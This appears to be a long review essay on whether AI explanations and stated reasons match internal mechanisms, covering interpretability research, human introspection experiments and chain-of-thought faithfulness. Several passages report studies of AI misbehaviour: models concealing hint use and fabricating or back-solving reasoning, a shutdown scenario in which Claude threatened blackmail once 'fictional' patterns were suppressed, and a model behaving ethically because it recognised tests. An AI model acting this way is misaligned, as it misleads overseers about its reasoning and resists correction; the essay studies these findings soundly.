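In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that adds numbers the way people add hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their network used 113 instead of 12. They trained it on 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the others, but after much more training it answered the others correctly too.

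A person could match its outputs with a short rule: add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network did something else. It represented each number *a* as a point on a circle, at an angle of *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It then combined the two points using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

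and gave each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is largest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. The neighbouring answers come very close, though. With *k* = 1 they score 0.998. The network therefore used five different values of *k* and added up the results, so that only the right answer scored highly on all of them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by intervention. When they removed the part of the computation that used one of the five values, the network got much worse, whereas removing the parts for other values did no harm.

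A few equations and five numbers describe most of this mechanism, but it isn't an if-then rule, and nobody could have guessed it from the outputs. The network answered the training pairs correctly both when it had memorised them and when it used trigonometry, so those answers couldn't show that its method had changed.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with slightly different designs learned two different methods for the same task. The Clock, the method Nanda and colleagues found, treats the two numbers as positions on a circle and adds their angles. The Pizza takes the midpoint between those positions.

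An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Each pair adds up to 4 on the clock, where 16 counts as 4, and all the halfway points for that total lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other total on the clock has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line. These lines divide the circle like a pizza. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which lies on every line. The network can make up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

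Clock and Pizza networks can both answer every question correctly, so even a rule that matches every answer doesn't show which of the two short mechanisms a network uses. Their confidence differs, because the Pizza method produces weaker evidence when two numbers are nearly opposite. Someone who knew both methods could look for that pattern, but someone who had thought only of the Clock would have no reason to.

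Large language models may do arithmetic in a less orderly way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside several of them, including Llama 3, for the parts that solve problems such as 226 − 68. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely, rather than a single procedure like the one children learn. One neuron might favour answers between 150 and 180 and another answers that end in 8, which together make 158 a strong candidate. Switching off neurons whose patterns fitted a problem harmed the model's performance on that problem more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

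In this case people can read many of the parts, but the full description is not short. The rule "subtract the second number from the first" matches the model's outputs whenever the model is right. It can't predict which problems the model will get wrong or what it will answer instead, but a list of the neurons' patterns might. The shortest rule for a task can therefore be a poor guide to a network that has learned it only approximately.

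### Which tasks have short rules

For tables of meaningful measurements, such as medical or credit records, short rules often do the task about as well as a neural network. It is less clear that they match the network's outputs, and a loan applicant needs rules that do if the bank keeps using the network. Researchers could easily find out by reporting how often the rules and the network agree, including on unusual cases, and by repeating the test with much larger networks.

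For exact mathematical tasks, a short rule for the right answers exists by definition, and small networks sometimes learn a mechanism that is also short. The arithmetic of language models shows that larger networks with many other things to learn don't always learn a short mechanism.

For images, Odense and d'Avila Garcez found rules for the last layer, but those rules depend on nodes that nobody has translated into anything visible. Simple rules mostly failed to describe the inner layers. For language, anchors are short but unreliable under some tests, and the more reliable reasons are long.

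Most of these methods build rules from pixels, words or single nodes. Rules built from the features that researchers have found inside language models, such as the feature for Texas, might be much shorter. Claude's two-step method for naming a state's capital can be stated as such a rule, but that rule covers only one type of question. Nobody knows how many such rules it would take to describe a whole language model.

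## Do the reasons a system states match what produced its output?

Researchers extracted the rules in the last section by studying networks from outside. With a language model, an easier option is to ask it why it gave an answer, which is how we usually find out why people do things.

If a model correctly states the reason for its answer, it may have some access to the process that produced the answer, or it may have just guessed the reason anyone would guess. Psychologists developed ways to distinguish these possibilities in people long before anyone could ask a machine to explain its answers.

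### What people say about their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected them, almost everyone denied it.

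In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when the researchers later asked them to name a detergent. Eight cues like this one doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

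People also cited causes that had no effect. Some students watched a film while someone ran a power saw in the corridor, and 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. But their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their behaviour by applying a general theory about what sort of thing affects what sort of response, rather than by consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. The best evidence comes from people who only read descriptions of the experiments. Their guesses about what would influence the participants closely resembled the participants' own reports, and were wrong in the same ways. If the participants had special access to their own minds, they should have done better than the people who only read the descriptions.

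On this theory, stated reasons are right whenever the common belief about what causes the behavior is right. Someone who says she jumped because of a loud bang is correct, but a bystander could have given the same explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson admit they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, so people might do better if they were trained to observe their thoughts or interrupted during a decision. Other psychologists criticised the statistics in several related studies and found clear evidence of self-knowledge when they reanalysed one.

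*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the stockings and that the last pair seemed softest, without knowing that its position made it seem so. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but her answer still doesn't adequately explain why she chose that pair, because its position may have been a large part of the reason.

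Another weakness of the stocking experiment is that it shows only that position affected the group. Any particular shopper might have picked the same pair wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

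People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Including switches that people mentioned only afterwards, the total was no more than 26 per cent. Many who didn't notice explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the face they had not chosen had, as if someone who had picked a blonde woman said that she liked her dark hair. Raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had switched found the explanations for switched choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real ones.

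Petter Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switches but were too polite to say so. In a later experiment with jams and teas instead of photographs, people noticed no more than a third of the switches.

These experiments give good reason not to trust an explanation just because it is fluent and specific. They don't show that people's reasons for their real choices are usually false. Some participants gave reasons that fitted the face they had originally chosen, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding, so their answers still reflected part of the real reason. Johansson and colleagues say only that, on a radical reading, made-up reasons could be the norm and true ones would need special evidence. *How something can be said about Telling More Than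 We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) notes that Nisbett and Wilson's article is among the most cited in research on consciousness, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wanted to know how Claude could add 36 and 59 without writing out its working. It might have memorised the answer, or it might have learned the method taught at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15, so you write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to make 9.

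The attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues instead showed one path through the network estimating the sum's approximate size and another working out its last digit, after which the network combined the two results. Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second finds that it ends in 5. Only 95 meets both conditions, and the network has reached it without carrying a digit.

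When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1.

The school method gives the same answer as Claude whenever Claude is right, so this explanation predicts most of Claude's outputs. But it describes the wrong steps, so it could mislead someone about Claude's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry will answer 85. Claude could also answer 85 if its estimate were too low, but a low estimate could also lead it to answer 63 to 31 + 42, where there is nothing to carry.

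Anthropic suggests that this happens because Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. If the text is "36 + 59 =", training makes "95" more likely, whatever internal method the model uses to get it. Training on people's explanations of how to add makes "carry the 1" more likely, because that is what people write. Training on these texts doesn't reward the model for describing the method it actually uses. Unless some other part of training does, we should expect the model's explanation to match its method only where it happens to add the way people say they do.

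Anthropic offers this as a possibility and hasn't tested it experimentally, but it fits what Nisbett and Wilson found. We would expect a well-read observer who had never looked inside the network to give the same answer as Claude.

Claude's answer can be read more charitably as a justification of the result. When a teacher asks a pupil how she got 95, the teacher often wants her to show that 95 is right, and explaining that she carried the 1 does that. Claude's answer justifies the sum in the same way, even though it is false as a report of what Claude did.

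### When the working comes before the answer

If a model writes out its working before it answers, the working can be part of what produces the answer, because the model predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has already written. For example, a model that writes "carry the 1" and then adds the 1 has done the step it describes. Developers now train many models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, because this often leads to better answers. But a model can write working that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

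Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the reasons a model states can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, several worked multiple-choice examples, arranged so that the right answer was always (A), and then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong. Their chains of thought gave other reasons for choosing (A) and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of 13 tasks.

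*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint about the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested option, the researchers concluded that the model had used the hint and checked whether its chain of thought included this. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

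This is a better test than the stocking experiment in one respect. Nobody can ask a shopper to choose again with no memory of having chosen before, but researchers can give a model the same question twice and change only the hint. (Models answer partly at random, so a single switch could still be a coincidence.)

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be true. Every step in it may be sound, and the model may have needed the hint only to decide between two plausible options. But anyone who asked why it chose one over the other would want to know about the professor's hint.

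The researchers who studied Claude's addition also found that the working it wrote out was sometimes false. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought matched its internal computation, since features for the square root of 64 were active inside the network. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily do, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If they suggested a final answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it. For example, if the answer should be 4 and the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5, a model can write that the cosine is 0.8 without calculating it.

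Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what Claude computes, even for short prompts, so finding no trace of a calculation doesn't prove that there was none. The cases where Claude worked backwards are better evidence of a mismatch, because the researchers found a process that conflicted with the one Claude wrote out.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, replied to this research in August 2025. It argued that models don't mention hints like the professor's opinion because they can use them without writing anything down. If a task is too hard to do that way, a model has to write out its working, and people can learn a lot by reading it. When METR gave models hints that took real calculation to use, their chains of thought almost always showed them using the hints.

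METR's reply seems right about hard tasks, and it shows that the 25 and 39 per cent figures aren't general measures of how faithful chains of thought are. But it also implies that chains of thought will become less informative about any given task as models learn to do more of it without writing out the steps.

### Testing whether models have access to their own states

Any observer could have given Claude's account of its addition, so the account was no evidence of self-knowledge. A correct report of something an observer couldn't have guessed would be better evidence. Jack Lindsey looked for such reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told Claude models that he might plant a thought in their internal activity, sometimes did so by adding the pattern for a concept, and asked what they noticed. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so a model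 could name it reliably only if its answer depended on the planted pattern. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most successful models, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), by Belinda Li and colleagues, describes training that rewards models for explaining their own workings correctly, which ordinary training may never do. Li and colleagues used interpretability experiments to find out, for example, which parts of an input affected a model's output, then trained models to predict the results. Models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly compared participants with observers, but found no such advantage.

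### The part of a model's activity that it can report

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which internal activity a model can put into words. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find this activity, they calculated how a slight change at one layer would affect what the model writes, either immediately or later. In a single text, the effect depends on what the text is about, so they averaged it over a thousand texts:

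*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

Here *h* is the activity at one layer and one position in the text, and *h*′ is the activity at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Multiplying *h* by *J* and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that *h* tends to make the model output at that position or a later one, whether or not it outputs them this time.

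Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that these words can describe. About 25 of its patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

In one test, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the top word was "Soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. So the pattern caused the report, and wasn't merely a record of a decision Claude had made elsewhere.

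The researchers also tested whether any pattern that stood for rugby would have worked equally well. They measured Claude's activity when it was about to discuss a concept, and separated the part inside the J-space from the rest. The part inside made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping it put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest at the same strength. That second figure fell to zero when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at a later layer. Claude can therefore report on a small part of what it represents, and the rest seems to affect its reports only through that part.

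Representations outside the J-space still affect what Claude does. When Claude continues a passage with fixed-width lines, it has to track line length, and it starts new lines in about the right places. No numbers appeared in the J-space during this task. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude correctly answered 46 characters. They then replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. Claude now answered 65, but the same replacement did not change where it started new lines when continuing the passage. So the number Claude reports can be correct without being what controls its behaviour.

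Even when a concept is in the J-space, it may not produce the output. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" was active whatever the task. When they replaced it with "French", Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If someone had asked the altered model what language it was writing in, it might have said French.

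In other tasks, the reportable concepts do produce the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8. The word "spider" was active while Claude worked out the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Similar replacements succeeded in 70 per cent of 50 such questions. If Claude explained its answer by saying the animal was a spider, it would be citing a concept it had used.

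The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, the theory of consciousness that inspired the research. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues say they think people have real introspective access to slow, step-by-step thought but invent explanations for much of their other thinking, as in the experiment with the switched photographs. They suggest that Claude's account of its addition is similarly invented, though they say the evidence is still thin.

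One of Gurnee and colleagues' examples makes their suggestion more plausible. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49. A model that reported those intermediate results would be right. But those results don't show how it added 4 and 17, and it might only be able to explain that step by describing the textbook method.

The research also supports METR's argument about written reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest patterns in the J-space at each position, over a wide range of layers, Claude could hardly answer questions that needed several silent steps. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. They conclude that Claude used the written steps to do work it would otherwise have had to do in the J-space.

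What models write may also omit important factors in the J-space. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never threatened to blackmail him. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "fake" and "fictional" were active in the J-space before Claude wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. An explanation of why it had made no threat that mentioned only its principles would therefore have left out a factor that affected its behaviour.

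Training a model to state reasons can apparently also change its behaviour to fit them. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained it on the behaviour itself. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" had become active in the J-space, and suppressing them undid part of the improvement.

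Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, replicated some of these findings on a model that anyone can download. But the method finds only concepts that a single token can name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they fit together, the problem Chalmers raised about a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active. And the researchers can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, so nobody can assume that a model's account of a new task comes from the process that carried it out.

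### What would make a stated reason an explanation

Suppose the bank uses a language model to judge applicants' letters, and the model's stated reason for marking our applicant down is that her letter was vague about her job. The bank can add the missing details and run the letter again. If the judgement stays the same, the vagueness probably didn't matter, or something else would have been enough to mark her down anyway. If the judgement improves, she has a reason she can act on, and it matters little to her whether the model had access to its own workings or guessed what readers dislike in a letter.

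The model might still have left out something that mattered more, such as her foreign-sounding name. Testing only the reasons it gave wouldn't reveal this, so the bank also has to change details the model didn't mention and see whether the judgement changes, much as Chen and colleagues did with their hints.

For an engineer to rely on a model's stated reasons without checking each one, the reasons also have to depend on whatever produced the output, so that if she changes the cause inside the network, the stated reason changes too. They should be more accurate than another model's guesses from the same text, or she could learn as much by asking that model.

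The soccer and rugby experiment comes close to meeting this standard, but it is an easy case because the output was itself a report of what Claude had in mind. A judgement about a letter may depend on many things that never enter the J-space, and the model would have to base its account of those on something else. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it apparently relied on how people explain addition.

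## Can internal mechanisms be identified and understood by people?

If people can't rely on a model's stated reasons without checking them, they can instead try to find the mechanism that produced the output. But the evidence may fit several mechanisms, current methods may recover too little of any of them, and people may not understand what the methods find.

### Many explanations for one small network

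Researchers often write as if each behaviour of a network had one correct mechanistic explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One of these networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of three nodes each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A program could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which steps the network used, and where in the network they happened.

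They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the nodes in each circuit with logical operations, such as AND and OR, that fitted the nodes' activity. On average, 535.8 different sets of labels fitted each circuit, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for nodes that matched its steps under interchange interventions, the swaps that researchers use to test causal abstraction. They tried only two algorithms, but both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

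Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had just one labelled circuit. The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logical operations at once, at least up to four, so a network with many tasks may have fewer rival explanations. But size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

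Some of these explanations are easy to reject. A circuit only had to give the right outputs to pass the test. Removing connections usually changes the totals at the remaining nodes, so many of the 85 circuits probably don't reproduce the full network's activity, and explanatory faithfulness requires that they do. The 159 matches also don't necessarily all conflict. A network could compute a value in one layer and pass it on to the next, and swapping that value in either layer would have the same effect. But two different algorithms both passed, which is harder to explain away.

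Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is one correct explanation to find, the "ur-explanation", which is an idealised account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that, as with scientific theories, an explanation that correctly predicts what happens at every layer is probably close to the truth. They think Nanda and colleagues' account of the network that adds numbers on a circle meets this standard. They think some other published explanations don't, because a network performs noticeably worse when researchers replace part of its computation with the explanation.

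But when two incompatible explanations both make the right predictions, this argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Only the full record of the arithmetic is certain to be unique, and nobody considers that a good explanation.

Whether this matters depends on who is using the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that one could require only that an explanation predict what a network does and allow people to control it. The engineer could then use either of two rival explanations, as long as it correctly predicted the effects of the changes she wanted to make. But if only one explanation of a refusal involved the applicant's race, a regulator would need a further experiment for which the two predicted different results. Choosing the simplest explanation might not help, because in these experiments simplicity never singled one out.

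### When any mapping is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interchange interventions, which are meant to rule out false explanations, can fail to rule out any explanation.

The difficulty comes from features that are spread across many nodes. Before swapping one, a researcher has to recode the layer's activity so that the feature occupies a place of its own. If *h* is the activity on the base input, *h*ₛ the activity on the source input, and *φ* the recoding, the activity after the swap is

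*h*′ = *φ*⁻¹(*φ*(*h*), with the chosen part taken from *φ*(*h*ₛ))

Most researchers restrict *φ* to rotations of the activity, and so assume that the network stores each feature along certain directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and growing evidence suggests that networks store some features in other ways.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few conditions, if *φ* can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task will pass the test on every network that solves it. The two most important conditions are that different inputs produce different activity at every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activity that would lead to it. They also assume that the possible inputs could be listed one by one, as texts and digital images could, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right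 order. They consider these conditions reasonable for real networks.

The bank example shows roughly why this happens. The analyst and her colleague disagreed about whether part of the network held the ratio of debt to income or only the debts. Each applicant produces a distinct pattern of activity, so an unrestricted recoding can identify which two applicants were combined in the swap and produce whatever activity leads to the decision that the theory predicts. The analyst could find a recoding that made the network refuse, her colleague could find one that made it approve, and both would report a perfect score.

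The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Using a small neural network as the recoding, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random. Those models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the recoding.

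Reassuringly, the recoding mostly failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training. Rotations also behaved more sensibly than complicated recodings. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues studied, the score with a rotation rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most complicated recoding scored almost perfectly from the beginning. They find this suggestive, but admit that they can't justify preferring rotations in general and advise researchers to decide case by case.

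The result is less of a problem for the experiment in which Claude answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues found the features for California with transcoders rather than by searching for a recoding that would produce the right capital, so they had far less freedom to create the result they were testing for. In general, an interchange intervention is stronger evidence if the researchers fixed the recoding before the test, or if it still works on new kinds of input.

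### What current methods recover

Researchers may recover only a small part of a mechanism, even if it is identifiable in principle. Attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of prompts, so published examples such as the Dallas prompt come from the successes. The researchers also reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

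The graphs also leave things out. The correction that makes the transcoders' output match the model's has no label, so any cause that passes through it is unexplained. A graph shows only the features that were active, so it may not explain why a model failed to do something. If a language model gave dangerous advice because a feature that normally triggers a refusal stayed off, the graph would not show that feature.

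Sparse autoencoders also have weaknesses. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to turn any activity inside a model into a list of readable features. The team's late 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that researchers had measured progress mainly by how closely an autoencoder reproduced a model's activity while using few features. They improved on this measure, but could not easily tell what a given error meant, or how small it had to be before anyone could rely on the features.

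The team learned more by trying the features on specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model. They were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

### The case against looking for mechanisms

Some critics think these problems are permanent. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists predict the weather from larger patterns rather than by following every molecule, and psychologists explain behavior without adding up the contributions of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers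 should also study larger patterns.

They also doubt that a short explanation could be accurate. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they suggest, the model wouldn't need to be so large. A summary is most likely to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott review past attempts and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". A 2020 paper found that some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values, so the maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in a language model called BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different dataset. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent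 months tracing how a model with 70 billion weights did one task, but the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

The argument about length is good against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but it doesn't apply to explaining one output. A person who wants to know why Claude answered "Austin" doesn't need to know how it writes poetry. The list of failures is informative but uneven. It includes saliency maps, which don't describe mechanisms at all, and the article doesn't discuss attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published two months earlier.

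Their preferred alternative, representation engineering, also shares much with the approach it would replace. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. This still involves looking inside the network and testing findings by intervention, but researchers don't try to trace each step. Hendrycks has worked on this method himself.

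Later research suggests that the verdict on returns was too harsh, but it supports the advice to study larger patterns. Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude's answers by replacing concepts in the J-space, without tracing a full circuit. But the J-space is only a small part of the model's activity, so this is not close to a complete account of the model.

### From full understanding to useful tasks

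Nanda's team has reached some of the same conclusions but still works on interpretability. It says it has moved from "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering" towards problems that matter for making advanced AI safe.

The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing pre-release tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern of activity in the model associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The paper notes that this simple step worked better than more complex methods.

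The result shows that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the tests, which is an explanation of the kind Woodward describes. It doesn't identify a mechanism, because it doesn't show how the model recognised a test or how that recognition changed its behaviour.

The team now wants researchers to choose a task on which success would be evidence of progress towards a real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and trying more complicated ones only if these fail. The team says full reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, but doesn't claim that it is impossible or that everyone should stop working on it.

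The danger is that nobody will look for understanding that doesn't immediately improve a score. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods need extra resources but must compete with methods that ignore a model's insides, so the work that survives is whatever scores best, whether or not it produces understanding. It also casts doubt on newer methods that describe a model's activity in sentences, because the program that writes the sentences can describe thoughts that the model didn't have. A commenter on the DeepMind post objects more broadly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for.

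These objections have some force, but the experience with sparse autoencoders shows that without a task to test against, researchers can improve a measure for months and not find out whether they understand a model any better. With a task, they can at least find out if they are wrong.

How much understanding is enough also depends on the use. A summary of Rob Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Nanda suggests that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help, if combined with other safeguards. That might be enough to notice that a model often thinks about deceiving its users. It would work less well for explaining a single output. If an answer depended on five concepts, and researchers had an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting each, they would find all five only 59 per cent of the time.

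### Whether hidden layers have meanings to recover

The computer scientist Walid Saba raised a more basic objection in 2023, arguing that whatever a language model knows is stored in billions of weights, none of which means anything on its own. He also argued that explaining an inference requires running it backwards, which is possible in a system of symbols because the parts of an expression remain visible. A network combines its numbers by operations such as addition, and the result doesn't show what went in. A total of 10, for example, could have come from 7 and 3 or from 6 and 4.

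Saba is right about individual weights, but the rest of his argument doesn't follow. Researchers can record the numbers that went into the total, so they don't have to work backwards from it. Even the total may be more informative than he suggests. In the small example of superposition, the pair (−0.5, 0.87) could only have meant Texas if the text mentioned one concept at a time. And if Sutter and colleagues are right that different inputs nearly always produce different activity, that activity still contains the information needed to recover the input.

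None of this shows that a person could understand what the activity means. A network might use a concept that has clear causes and effects but that we have no word for. The decision to refuse our applicant might depend on a combination of eleven spending habits that matters only among people who moved house in the last year. A researcher could find the pattern, switch it off and measure the effect, and still be unable to say what it represented.

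Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people don't yet have from "alien concepts", which people couldn't acquire even with a good explanation and plenty of time. If a network's important computations depended on many alien concepts, mechanistic interpretability would fail however good its tools became.

They call the hope that this won't happen the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided its explanations are no more complex than some limit. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. People may need notes, computers and a great deal of time. The principle concerns whether a reasonably short explanation exists, not how hard it would be to find.

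Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that the principle is true. They present it as something researchers need to be true, which is a reason to investigate it but not to believe it. They also don't yet say how to measure the complexity it refers to. Until someone does, a defender could always say that a system nobody understood was over the complexity limit.

Limited evidence suggests that people can learn concepts from a machine. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters became better at solving similar positions. But the researchers had selected patterns that seemed teachable, and grandmasters are already experts, so we can't tell from this result how many of AlphaZero's other concepts a person could learn.

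Researchers' findings also depend on the concepts they begin with. A sparse autoencoder's design assumes that features are rarely active and stored along directions, so it can only find features like that. A different design can produce a different list of features from the same network. The right level of detail depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision.

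Once the engineer has said which features she means and how large an error she will accept, whether her explanation is correct depends on the network, not on her taste. But engineers with different aims may produce correct explanations that look quite different.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

A more radical response is to stop requiring that people understand the explanation. An explanation a million lines long may still be useful if a computer can use it to answer questions about a network, such as how often the network will make a certain mistake.

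Jason Gross and colleagues tried a strict version of this in 2024. They trained small networks similar to language models to pick the largest number in a list, then wrote computer-assisted proofs that a network would be right at least a certain percentage of the time. One way to prove this is to run the network on every possible list, which for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, cases. A proof can be much shorter if it uses the network's mechanism. For example, if a network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, researchers can check those two steps separately instead of every list.

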